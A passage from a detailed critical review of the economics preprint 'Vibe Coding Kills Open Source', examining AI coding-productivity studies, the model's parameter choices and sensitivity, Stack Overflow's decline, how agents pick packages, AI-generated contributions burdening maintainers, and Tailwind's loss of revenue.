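The 19 per cent comes from a much stronger study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large, mature open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take. The equivalent of a coin toss then determined whether they could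 use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Hackaday reported the result as a 19 per cent fall in productivity, which is slightly too high, because someone who takes 19 per cent longer over each task gets about 16 per cent less done in an hour.

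These programmers were very unlike Karpathy's vibe coder. They knew their code well and submitted it to projects with strict standards, where another developer usually reviewed it. In the preprint's terms they were developers, and the trial didn't measure whether they had stopped reading other projects' documentation. The trial does bear on the other half of the preprint's argument, that AI makes software cheaper to build. If AI still slowed such people down, the preprint would be overstating the gain to open source and understating the decline. But Becker and colleagues studied developers maintaining established projects, while the model's cost saving comes from assembling new programs out of existing packages.

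Michels and colleagues suspect that this difference explains much of the disagreement between productivity studies. They conjecture that AI raises productivity on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature code. None of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this. If they are right, the preprint's typical user, who builds a script or an internal tool, is doing the kind of work where AI helps most.

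### What later studies found

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why it didn't produce a reliable answer in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, so some didn't take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would often have been the ones where AI helped most.

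The raw results still changed a lot from the first trial. With AI, returning developers took 18 per cent less time and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved because of the missing people and tasks. Michels and colleagues mistakenly describe the result for the original group as "essentially unchanged", when it went from 19 per cent more time with AI in the first trial to 18 per cent less in the second.

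Other estimates from 2026 are larger but less certain. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its own staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, and called this a soft upper bound on the real benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts even the lower numbers, because the developers in its first trial had so badly misjudged their own productivity.

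The tools have also kept improving. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older model Opus 4.6. All participants used AI, so the pilot can't replace the 2025 trial, but it shows how quickly a figure from early 2025 goes out of date.

The best successor to Uplevel's study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 per cent and the number of changes submitted for review by 23 per cent. The firms' finished output didn't rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more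 than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, which gives some support to Hackaday's complaint about quality. It also suggests that programmers at these firms had not forgotten the code existed, since checking it had become the bottleneck.

Mert Demirer and two colleagues found a similar gap, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but started only 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases than developers without them.

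Even up-to-date productivity figures like these wouldn't test the preprint. Suppose agents now make packages twice as useful to the average user, which is the top of the range in METR's survey. With θ at 3, the preprint's equations then predict that 87.5 per cent of users go through agents, 90 per cent fewer developers start projects, and users end up 54 per cent worse off. If only 70 per cent of users go through agents, the same doubling implies a θ of about 1.7. In that case, 71 per cent fewer developers start projects, but users end up about 12 per cent worse off. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing what share of a package's users still reach it directly.

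## What an unreviewed economic model can show

Koren and colleagues built a model, chose values for its parameters and worked out what would follow. They didn't measure several of the quantities involved, including the share of users who still come directly. How far readers can rely on the result depends on who has checked it, where the parameter values came from and how much the result changes when those values change.

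### Who has checked it

arXiv's moderators check that a submission is research and that it belongs in the subject category its authors chose, but they don't check whether it is right. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) issues discussion papers by its affiliated economists, who include Koren and Békés, so that colleagues can comment on work in progress. Inclusion in the series doesn't show that a paper's argument holds.

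At a journal, an editor sends the paper to referees, usually two or three other economists. They read the proofs, question the assumptions and ask for changes. Some journals also rerun the paper's code. Referees seldom collect their own data, and a theoretical paper can pass review with assumptions that nobody has tested.

The preprint doesn't seem to have been published in a journal yet. In late November 2026, *Details about Miklós Koren*, a page in the economics research index EconPapers, still listed it as CEPR discussion paper 21145, with no journal version. The author's entry dates from July, so a recent acceptance could be missing. Ten months without a journal would be normal anyway. According to the same page, Koren's *Imported Inputs and Productivity* took four years to go from working paper to the American Economic Review, and *Technological Diversification* took nine.

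The preprint has probably changed since January. In July, Learner described experiments that Koren and colleagues ran with six coding models, but the text dated 23 January contains no experiments. The abstract they gave CEPR in February is identical to the January one. Learner also quoted the sentence that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" under the traditional business model, which was already in the January text. Koren and colleagues therefore appear to have added evidence and kept their conclusion. The outlets that reported the preprint in January and early February described a version without the experiments.

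That early text reads like a draft in places. According to the introduction, the policy section will discuss how to measure users' readiness to switch to AI, but it doesn't.

### "Paper", "pre-print" and "study"

Hackaday called "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" a "pre-print paper" based on "observed patterns and some modelling", which is accurate but vague. PC Gamer called it a "newly-published paper". Posting a paper on arXiv does make it public, but many readers will take "published" to mean that a journal accepted it. 404 Media and Masiero called it a "study". Economists also use that word for pure theory, but to most other people it suggests that someone measured something.

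The verbs an outlet uses matter more than what it calls the paper. Slashdot reported that four economists had built a model of open source and drawn a conclusion from it, so readers could tell that the result came from a model. Masiero also explains that there is a model. Dataconomy wrote that vibe coding "may erode" open source. Readers of 404 Media, which wrote as if the killing were already under way, or of SlashGear, which reported the conclusions as findings, would reasonably think that somebody had counted projects disappearing. LeadDev, a site for people who manage software engineers, correctly calls it a "pre-print paper", but first states as fact that AI is speeding up the breakdown of open source's economic model.

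"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is easy to misread as a report of observations, because theorists describe what happens inside a model in the present tense. The phrase "reduces the availability and quality of OSS" describes a result of the model, but an observation would be worded the same way. PC Gamer quoted two sentences, including the one with this phrase, but not the abstract's earlier statement that the authors developed a model.

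The table sorts some of the preprint's main statements by kind.

| Statement | Kind | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to ChatGPT cut Stack Overflow activity by about 25 per cent within six months | Data | A comparison with platforms whose users had limited access |
| Traffic to Tailwind's documentation fell by about 40 per cent | Data | One company's own report |
| Project quality follows a Pareto distribution | Assumption | Roughly, the distribution of GitHub stars |
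| A user who switches to an agent brings the maintainer nothing | Assumption | The authors' reasoning |
| People switch between direct and agent use more readily than between packages | Assumption | Reasoning, and the speed of adoption |
| There will be fewer packages, of lower average quality, and users will be worse off | Deduction | Algebra from the assumptions |
| Agent users must bring in 84 per cent of the old reward to keep entry where it was | Deduction | Algebra, plus the chosen parameter values |

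The data in the January preprint don't test the deductions, because nobody compared the number or quality of packages before and after coding agents arrived. The algebra guarantees the deductions if the assumptions hold, but gives no support for them otherwise.

On the social network Bluesky, Koren argued that engagement is lost, asking how a human user is engaged with the people behind a library if Claude selects and imports it. He allowed that "we can debate the magnitude". This concedes more than it may seem to, because the long-run theorem requires a complete loss of engagement.

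### Where the parameters come from

Koren and colleagues found no estimate for open source of σ, which measures how readily users swap one package for another. They instead took 1.5 from a 2005 paper by Matthew Clements and Hiroshi Ohashi on how the variety of available games affected demand for video game consoles in the United States. Koren and colleagues argue that packages are harder to swap than games, which would make 1.5 an upper bound. If this is right, their figures understate the harm, because a lower σ means that users suffer more when packages disappear.

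That argument is fair for something like a database, but weak for the many small packages that do the same job as several others. With σ at 1.5, the model implies that doubling the number of packages, with average quality unchanged, would make users 59 per cent better off. Koren and colleagues count 840,419 JavaScript repositories published on npm, the main registry for that language, but only 392,828 projects that another project has ever depended on. It is hard to believe that another 840,000 would make JavaScript programmers more than 50 per cent better off. With σ at 4, the gain would be 19 per cent. Agents may also be raising σ, since they can rewrite a program to use a different library, but the model holds it fixed.

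To estimate γ, which describes how unequal projects are in quality, the authors used GitHub stars as a stand-in for users. They ranked repositories by stars and measured how steeply rank changes with the number of stars. In the model, that slope equals γ/σ. The slope was 1.08 for the full sample, 1.33 for the top 75 per cent, 1.80 for the top half, 2.24 for the top tenth and 2.07 for the top twentieth. They set it at 2 and multiplied by a σ of 1.5 to get γ = 3, so any error in the video-game figure behind σ carries over into γ.

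The Pareto assumption fits the data only loosely, because a true Pareto distribution would give the same slope in every slice of the data, and these slopes differ. The model's result that extra entry leaves the number of packages unchanged holds only if the fit is exact.

β, the weight of existing software in making new software, comes from studies of how much a firm's output rises with each of its inputs. In technology firms, 1 per cent more labour goes with 0.6 to 0.7 per cent more output, and 1 per cent more software and other intangible assets with 0.03 to 0.36 per cent more. Koren and colleagues treat software as about half as important as labour and set β at one third. Their choice matches the high end of the estimates for software and other intangible assets, which is twelve times the low end.

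Then there is θ, which measures how easily people switch between direct use and agents. The authors worked backwards from their formula for the usefulness of agents, u = (1−v)^(−1/θ), which rearranges to

θ = −ln(1−v) / ln u

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" reports that the productivity experiments and observed adoption imply a θ of about 2.8, but it doesn't give the adoption share used. A 56 per cent productivity gain with 71 per cent adoption produces that figure, as does a 26 per cent gain with 48 per cent adoption. But the preprint's own estimate is that AI writes about 30 per cent of Python code. Combining that share with the 26 per cent gain gives a θ of roughly 1.5, the same as σ, and users would then neither gain nor lose.

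The experiments measured programmers' output, not the usefulness of packages, and the model shows how much that difference matters. At the preferred values, agents make packages 49 per cent more useful, but before any feedback a developer gets only about 14 per cent more software for the same cost, because packages are only one ingredient in the work. That is well below the 26 to 56 per cent gains in the experiments from which the authors derived θ.

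Newer data widen the range. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 per cent once interactive agents were added, and by 180 per cent with autonomous agents. If 70 per cent of users go through agents, a gain of 180 per cent implies a θ of about 1.2. At the same share, the study's 30 per cent rise in releases, which MIT Sloan reported, implies a θ of about 4.6. The choice between counting commits and counting releases can therefore determine whether θ is above or below σ, and so whether users lose or gain.

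### How far the result moves

In the long-run case, the preprint's formula for user utility simplifies to

U/U₀ = (1−v)^[(1/σ − 1/θ) · γ/(γ−β)]

The last fraction is always positive, so users lose if θ is greater than σ and gain if θ is smaller. The values of β and γ affect only the size of the change. The next table shows the results of the preprint's equations for other values, with v held at 0.7. Where σ changes, γ also changes to keep γ/σ at 2, as in the star data.

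| Values | Entry | Shared packages | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (σ = 1.5, θ = 3, γ = 3, β = 1/3) | −74% | −70% | −36% |
| β = 2/3 | −79% | −70% | −40% |
| γ = 1.62, from the slope for the full sample | −75% | −70% | −40% |
| σ = 1.2, γ = 2.4 | −76% | −70% | −50% |
| σ = 3, γ = 6 | −70% | −70% | no change |
| σ = 4, γ = 8 | −69% | −70% | +11% |
| Vibe discount (ρ) of 0.5 | −32% | −35% | +14% |

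With σ at 4, users end up 11 per cent better off, although 69 per cent fewer developers start a project. Open source would still shrink drastically, as the title suggests, but the abstract's claim about welfare would be wrong. Koren and colleagues already rule out a value of 4 in the preprint, arguing that 1.5 is an upper bound. σ would have to be double their figure just to reach the break-even point. How convincing this argument is depends on how much one trusts a comparison between JavaScript packages and 1990s console games.

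None of this changes the predicted fall in shared packages, which depends only on v and the vibe discount, the fraction of the reward lost when a user switches. The long-run theorem sets that discount at 1. At the preferred values, users break even when the discount is about 0.65, so that a user who switches still brings in 35 per cent of the old reward. Entry and the number of packages would then both be down by about 45 per cent. Keeping entry at its old level would require 84 per cent of the old reward, so between about 35 and 84 per cent, open source shrinks while its users do better.

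The preprint's conclusion gives the threshold for falling quality as σ/θ, which is 0.5 here. That is correct only while few people use agents. The threshold rises to 0.65 when 70 per cent do.

### The authors' own caveats

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out collaboration within teams, which they think makes little difference, and network effects beyond the software-begets-software loop, which could speed up a decline. The model has no separate sector of companies that sell one product to many clients. It also treats using a package directly and using it through an agent as substitutes, although an agent may overlook parts of a large package.

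The most important limitation the authors mention is that packages in the model differ only in quality. In practice, some are infrastructure that many programs depend on and few people notice, while others are applications with a large audience. They expect that vibe coding could produce winners as well as losers. Maintainers of little-noticed packages have less attention to lose, so cutting every maintainer's reward by the same 70 per cent probably overstates the damage to infrastructure and may understate the damage to well-known frameworks.

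"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" also says that measuring how readily users switch to agents, and how strongly existing software leads to new software, "remains essential". Its list doesn't mention the fixed number of users or the absence of a stage at which a maintainer gives up, which matter at least as much as teamwork.

### What referees could settle

A careful referee would find some mistakes. The preprint treats too little entry as equivalent to too few shared packages, but in its equations the number of packages doesn't depend on entry. It also states that entry is less attractive when quality is more unequal, but the relevant equation implies the opposite if costs stay the same. That equation simplifies to m = πσ/(γΦ), where m is entry, π the reward per user and Φ the cost of development, and more inequality means a lower γ, which raises m. In a note on the star data, the preprint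 takes the steeper slope among top repositories as a sign of stronger concentration, when a steeper slope means weaker concentration. None of these mistakes affects the long-run formulas, which follow from the assumptions.

Referees could also ask for the adoption share behind θ and for the results of a check at β = 2/3, which the calibration section mentions without giving figures. They might well insist on a title that includes the condition.

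Reading the preprint wouldn't reveal the true values of σ and the vibe discount. Estimating σ would require evidence on what users do when a package disappears or changes its licence, including how many find a substitute and how much worse off they are with it. Estimating the vibe discount would require records of what maintainers earned, in money or job offers, from each kind of user.

The model makes one prediction that ordinary GitHub data could check. At the preferred parameter values, when only developers use AI, the fraction of projects they share falls by 14 per cent and average quality rises by 5 per cent. Once users switch to AI as well, both changes reverse, leaving the fraction shared 16 per cent higher than before AI and average quality 5 per cent lower.

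*Generative AI and the division of labor in Knowledge Work* (Lefrere, Poinsignon and colleagues, 2026), a draft marked preliminary, reports that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 there were fewer public open-source repositories per developer, and those that survived were of higher quality. This looks like the developers-only case, in which open source benefits. But a public repository isn't quite the same as a shared package, and the ChatGPT of 2022 didn't choose and install packages for anyone. If users have since switched to agents in large numbers, the same comparison with data from 2026 should show quality falling.

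## Does AI use cut contact between users and maintainers?

The preprint's pessimistic result starts from the claim that people who work through an AI agent stop reading documentation, reporting bugs and discovering projects. Programmers have clearly changed one related habit and now ask very few questions in public. The evidence on documentation comes mostly from Tailwind, whose traffic fell, and the evidence on bug reports is mixed.

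### The decline of Stack Overflow

Koren and colleagues cite a study of Stack Overflow by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs. The study compared activity there with activity on Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so ChatGPT was replacing more than beginners' questions.

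The number of questions on the site kept falling. According to Learner, it went from more than 100,000 a month just before ChatGPT to fewer than 1,500 in June 2026, a fall of more than 98 per cent. The response rate halved, from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. *Can Open Source Survive AI?* (2026) points out that by December 2025 the monthly total was lower than in the site's first month in 2008. These later figures have no comparison group, and the fall may be partly self-reinforcing, because people have less reason to ask questions when fewer get answered.

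Several Hackaday readers objected that Stack Overflow had itself driven people away. One asked why anyone would risk public ridicule there when a language model would just answer the question. Another replied that people who hadn't searched for an existing answer deserved the rough reception.

Rudeness doesn't explain when people left Stack Overflow, though it may explain why they were glad to go. The site had a reputation for rudeness long before 2022, and the mathematics forums in the study ran on the same network under similar rules. The objection still matters for maintainers, because a project's own friendly forum might keep its users' questions if rudeness was the main cause, but wouldn't help much if people left because AI was more convenient.

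Stack Overflow is also an indirect measure of contact with maintainers, because other users wrote many of the answers. A maintainer could learn from the site what confused people, and newcomers could see that a package had active users. 小爪 writes that users now get answers in private chats and AI companies get the data, but the public stock of answers doesn't grow. Some maintainers may be relieved to answer fewer basic questions. Stack Overflow's decline therefore shows that programmers readily replace people with AI when they need help, but it doesn't show how much maintainers lost.

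### Downloads without engagement

The experiments with six coding models come closer to testing the premise. In them, often-recommended packages gained downloads but not engagement. Learner's article covers the experiments in one sentence and gives no method, sample or effect size, so readers can't tell how the researchers measured engagement or how big the "large" increase in downloads was.

The method matters because models don't recommend packages at random. They may recommend packages that were already becoming popular, whose downloads would have grown anyway. A convincing test would compare packages with similar histories, only some of which the models recommended, or look at what happened when a new version of a model recommended different packages.

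Downloads are also a poor count of users. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares 51 frameworks for building AI agents. Anthropic's toolkit has about 104 million downloads a month but only 3,300 GitHub stars, while MetaGPT has 67,500 stars and 42,000 downloads. Other packages install Anthropic's toolkit automatically, and automated testing systems can download the same package repeatedly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which tracks downloads from the main JavaScript and Python registries, warns that its counts include automatic updates. A package can therefore gain millions of downloads without engagement even if no AI agent chose it.

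Even if the experiments measured everything well, Learner's description fits two situations. In one, direct users switch to agents and the maintainer stops hearing from them. In the other, agents bring in people who would never have used the package, while existing users contact the maintainer as much as before. In both cases, downloads rise and engagement doesn't, but only in the first does the maintainer lose contact with existing users. The preprint's premise requires engagement to fall, not just to lag behind downloads.

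There is better evidence on whether a higher download count in itself benefits a maintainer. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, researchers bought stars for a random set of GitHub repositories containing new Python packages, and in a second experiment manipulated packages' download numbers. Neither experiment found a detectable effect on later downloads or on activity in the repositories. Higher counts therefore don't seem to attract people to new packages, which supports the preprint's assumption that a download by an agent brings the maintainer little. A well-known maintainer might still impress an employer with a high download count.

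### How agents choose packages

Two studies support part of Hackaday's claim that models pick the libraries most common in their training data. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested eight models and found that they overused well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical work in Python. In the worst cases, nearly half of this use was unnecessary, judging by reference solutions to the same tasks. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) gave six models Python problems from Stack Overflow. The models mostly chose libraries that don't come with Python, and the median library had 6,962 stars, though at least one had none.

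Neither result proves that the models were copying the most common choice in their training data. They may have picked popular libraries because those are often good and well documented. A Hackaday reader also pointed out that people choosing without AI tend to take whatever is prominent on Google. AI's effect on new libraries therefore depends on whether agents favour established ones more than a hurried programmer using a search engine does.

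Agents may be less conservative than the chatbots in those two studies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined nearly 27,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents and found that the agents used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. An agent working inside an existing project can see which libraries the project already uses, so some of that diversity probably comes from people's earlier choices.

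Models also still name packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models from 2026 and found that between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of their package mentions were invented. In 2024 the average was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The worst models have improved a lot, but the best 2026 model is no better than the best 2024 model, which had a rate of 3.59 per cent. An agent that tries to install an invented package will usually get an error and try something else, but if an attacker has already registered the name, the agent could install malicious code. A model that invents names is evidently relying on memory at least some of the time, as Hackaday suspects.

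CNCF's *How cloud native goes AI native* (2026), an opinion article from the foundation that looks after much of the software used to run cloud services, describes a different bias. It argues that AI often skips established security and policy tools because using them properly takes extra steps and extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If this is right, an agent can pass over even a famous project when it takes the quickest route to a working demonstration.

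Koren has a related concern about new projects. 404 Media asks in its subheading who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up. Hackaday writes that vibe coding makes starting a new project significantly harder, but this conflates creating a project with finding users for it. Creating one has become easier. In *AI has taken over open source* (2026), the security company Socket reports that AI is more than doubling the number of new npm packages each month.

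Socket's evidence for AI's share is indirect. It looked in the packages' introductory files for em dashes, which AI tools overuse, and found them in more than 30 per cent of recent packages, compared with a normal level of about 5 per cent. If every AI-written introduction contained an em dash, AI's share would be roughly a quarter, which isn't enough to double the total. The share could be higher, because many AI-written introductions probably have no em dash. Whatever the share, each new package competes with more packages for attention.

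In the preprint's strictest case, maintainers get no reward from people who use their packages through AI agents. If agents prefer famous packages, a new package therefore loses users, but its maintainer loses no income. The preference would affect income if these users brought maintainers some reward, for example if AI companies paid for the packages their agents use.

### Too much contact

Many maintainers complain instead that AI use brings them too much contact. Stenberg was writing about poor AI-generated security reports in January 2024, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. That was a year before Karpathy coined "vibe coding" and two years before the preprint. Such reports eventually led him to end cURL's bug bounty.

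In October, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covered a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three, and maintainers worried more about burnout than about the code. Most maintainers had received more contributions since generative AI became widely used.

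The survey's category combines the quality of a change with whether AI generated it, although AI can generate good changes and people can write bad ones without it. Guido van Rossum told Learner that Python had always attracted contributions of little value, such as the results of running a spellchecker over the documentation. The figures are also estimates by people who find the work tiring. Contributors gave a more favourable account, with six in ten saying they went through AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it.

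AI's share is much smaller among changes that projects have accepted. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used packages. The share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. The true share must be higher, since about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention their use of AI. The gap between the declared share and the survey's estimate could mean that maintainers reject most AI-written contributions, that contributors don't declare them, or both.

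Even useful contributions take work to accept. Earlier studies cited in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that projects were more likely to merge agent-written changes when a reviewer gave actionable feedback. In the Linux Foundation survey, more maintainers said newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less. Three in four of the maintainers surveyed use AI to help vet submissions.

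In January tldraw closed to outside contributions, and Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, describes a growing list of other maintainers who no longer accept pull requests. By May GitHub had introduced new policies and features to deal with the influx of AI-generated contributions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026). But only one in ten projects in the Linux Foundation survey forbids AI-assisted contributions, while about a third formally allow them.

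Stenberg has received good AI-assisted security reports since the spring, so Hackaday's claim that a language model won't submit usable bug reports is now wrong. These reports don't refute the preprint, though, because they came from people who went looking for flaws in cURL. The preprint is about the programmer who runs into a bug while building something else, and whose agent works around it without reporting it to anyone.

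### Two different harms

Lost contact and unwanted contact can affect the same project, but they work differently.

| | Lost contact | Unwanted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | Users who leave packages to an agent | People who send in AI-written changes and reports |
| What the maintainer loses | Reputation, customers and job offers | Time |
| Where it belongs in the preprint's model | Reward per user (π) | Cost of sharing and upkeep (τ) |
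| Projects most exposed | New and marginally successful ones, according to Koren | Large ones, according to the Linux Foundation survey |
| A possible remedy | Payment for use by agents | Filtering or refusing contributions |

In the model, the number of shared packages is proportional to π/τ, so the two harms multiply. If unwanted contributions raised τ by a quarter, the number of packages would fall by a fifth even if every user still came directly. If 70 per cent of users also went through agents and brought no reward, the number would fall by 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without the rise in τ.

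AI can also reduce τ. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes a 15-year-old WordPress plugin to which he made only seven commits in 2023. Agents now do the chores he dreaded, while he reads every change and makes the decisions himself. In the Linux Foundation survey, people who used AI said it cut the time they spent reviewing code by more than 40 per cent. If all the costs of sharing and upkeep fell by 40 per cent, the fall in packages in the model would shrink from 70 to 50 per cent. This estimate is generous, because reviewing is only part of upkeep and programmers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

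Balter's story also includes a stranger who maintained the plugin before AI agents began working on it. Projects find people like this through direct contact, and neither lower costs nor a filter on contributions would replace them.

Several accounts merge the two harms. Hackaday moves from lost attention to AI slop without mentioning that the preprint's long-run result doesn't depend on slop. OpenChain Project (2026), a Linux Foundation project for companies that use open source, presents exhausted reviewers and invisible maintainers as parts of one crisis. ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* lists Tailwind, which lost visitors, alongside cURL, which received too many reports. 小爪 distinguishes a blocked queue of contributions from a shrinking supply of public answers, but attributes both to AI moving conversations out of public communities.

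It makes some sense to tell the two stories together, because one harm can lead to the other. A project that shuts out contributions to save time also loses contact with people who might have become maintainers. Learner describes how contributors used to learn a project gradually until its maintainers trusted them with more, and he doubts that someone who merely points an AI tool at the code will learn much about it. But a report is wrong to treat slop as evidence for the preprint's claim that AI use reduces contact, since slop reaches a maintainer only when people contact the project.

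### Importing or rewriting

The preprint also assumes that people who use agents still use open-source packages. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests imported a library, but just over 1 per cent added a new dependency.

The 1 per cent figure doesn't show that agents avoid packages, because a pull request usually alters a small part of a program that already has the packages it needs. A program built from scratch with AI needs either new packages or equivalent code written by the agent, and changes to existing projects are poor evidence of which is more common.

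In the best-known case of rewriting, the internet company Cloudflare announced in February 2026 that it had used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, in a week. Around the same time, tldraw discussed moving its tests to a private repository in case someone used an AI agent to reconstruct the program from them. Steve Ruiz later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

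Bleasel argues that the Next.js case changes less than it appears to. The framework's licence already let Cloudflare copy the code, and copying was never expensive. He thinks a project's value lies in things a copy doesn't provide, such as its community and the people who have spent years on the problem. Cloudflare also had a commercial reason to make a version that suited its hosting service, while a programmer who needs a website has no such reason. Cloudflare's replacement uses Vite, so the rewrite swapped one open-source dependency for another.

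Maintenance also limits how much rewriting makes sense. 小爪 repeats Stenberg's remark to Learner that first writing the code was never the problem, and that the hard part is fixing bugs in the years that follow. A team that replaces a package with its own code has to do that work itself or rely on AI to do it. A function that rounds dates needs much less of this work than a library that encrypts messages, which needs a quick fix whenever someone finds a flaw. Small utility packages are therefore the most at risk of being replaced.

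## Does that contact pay for open source?

The preprint's second premise is that a maintainer's reward falls as direct use falls. Evidence of lost contact can't show whether this is true, because a maintainer whose employer pays for the work can stop hearing from users without losing income. The effect depends on where the reward comes from, and the January preprint gives revenue figures for only one project, Tailwind CSS.

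### Tailwind before and after the layoffs

Tailwind Labs, the company behind the framework, earned its money by selling ready-made page templates and components for a one-time payment of three or four hundred dollars. In January its chief executive, Adam Wathan, said that documentation traffic was down about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80 per cent, while the framework kept growing. Willison (2026) quoted the statement on his blog, and the press repeated the figures. Wathan had just laid off three of his four engineers, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*.

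Wathan wrote this on GitHub, where someone had proposed a version of the documentation that language models could read more easily. On the day of the layoffs, someone else complained that he was ignoring the proposal. He answered that the feature would send fewer people to the website, which was how the company sold its products. The change would therefore help people use the framework but hurt the business that paid for it, which is the conflict the preprint describes.

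Koren and colleagues also plot Tailwind's rising weekly downloads against the falling number of Stack Overflow questions about it. The drop in questions adds little evidence, since questions were falling across the whole site.

Wathan's two percentages only partly fit the premise, because something other than lost visits caused much of the fall in revenue. If revenue had fallen in proportion to visits, a 40 per cent drop in traffic would have left it at 60 per cent of its old level. It was at about 20 per cent, so each visit brought in only about a third as much as before.

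In "What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?", an interview with Rob Walling on the podcast *Startups for the Rest of Us*, Wathan suggested several causes for the decline in revenue. Revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023, when most web developers had already heard of Tailwind. Because each customer paid only once, the company needed a steady supply of people new to the framework, and that supply was running out. Free competitors had also appeared. AI was competing with the company's products too, since a developer who can ask AI for a page layout has less reason to buy a template. Wathan called AI a big part of the story but not all of it.

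AI can harm Tailwind by replacing its paid templates or by keeping developers away from its documentation, and the preprint's model includes only the second. A developer could read the documentation every day, see every advertisement in it, and still let AI design the page instead of buying a template. Walling said that a few other sellers of programming components were suffering too, but he attributed this to developers letting AI write the code, so his remark is not evidence that lost visits caused the harm. The same doubt applies to Josh Comeau, the course seller in Learner's article, because some of his missing students may know about the course but no longer want to learn what AI can do for them.

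The decline was slow enough for Wathan to miss it. Revenue was dropping by about $15,000 a month, and each month he assumed it would fall no further. Towards the end of 2025, he plotted the trend and saw that within six or seven months the company wouldn't be able to pay its staff. Walling thinks an annual subscription would have softened the decline. Wathan doubts it, because customers who preferred to generate their designs would have cancelled.

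After Wathan described the layoffs on his own podcast, the episode spread widely and companies that had shown little interest in sponsoring Tailwind began to do so. Several were AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. By the time he spoke to Walling, sponsorship alone covered all the company's expenses. Sponsors get exposure on the website and more direct access to the team when they find a bug.

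On 9 September, Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the e-commerce company was taking over the business. The framework keeps its free licence and the same team maintains it, but the commercial products are closed to new customers. By then developers and their tools were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week.

Tailwind's business failed much as one would expect from the preprint's argument, but the software survived. In about eight months, the company's income went from depending on visits to hardly depending on them.

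Few projects could expect a rescue like Tailwind's. In a 2025 survey that BetaKit cites, 51 per cent of respondents used Tailwind, and Shopify had built its own products with it for years. Wathan told Walling that press coverage made sponsoring Tailwind good publicity, and he called the rescue a welcome surprise. The maintainer of a little-known package could lose the same share of income without any press coverage. Shopify's developers also adopted Tailwind when people still chose their frameworks themselves, and a framework released today may never gain a user like Shopify.

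Tailwind is close to the purest case of the preprint's "traditional business model", since it sells in one place and customers have one way of finding it. It shows that a project can depend on direct contact for nearly all its income, but not how many projects do. Most packages have nothing to sell in their documentation.

### The objection that open source isn't a business

The most common objection in January was that hardly any open source earns money this way. One Hacker News reader couldn't think of a single project that did, and thought that most projects earn nothing and the rest rely mainly on business sponsors, support contracts and grants. Another wrote that "most" maintainers make exactly zero dollars. Tailwind does earn money this way, but one counterexample doesn't refute the general point.

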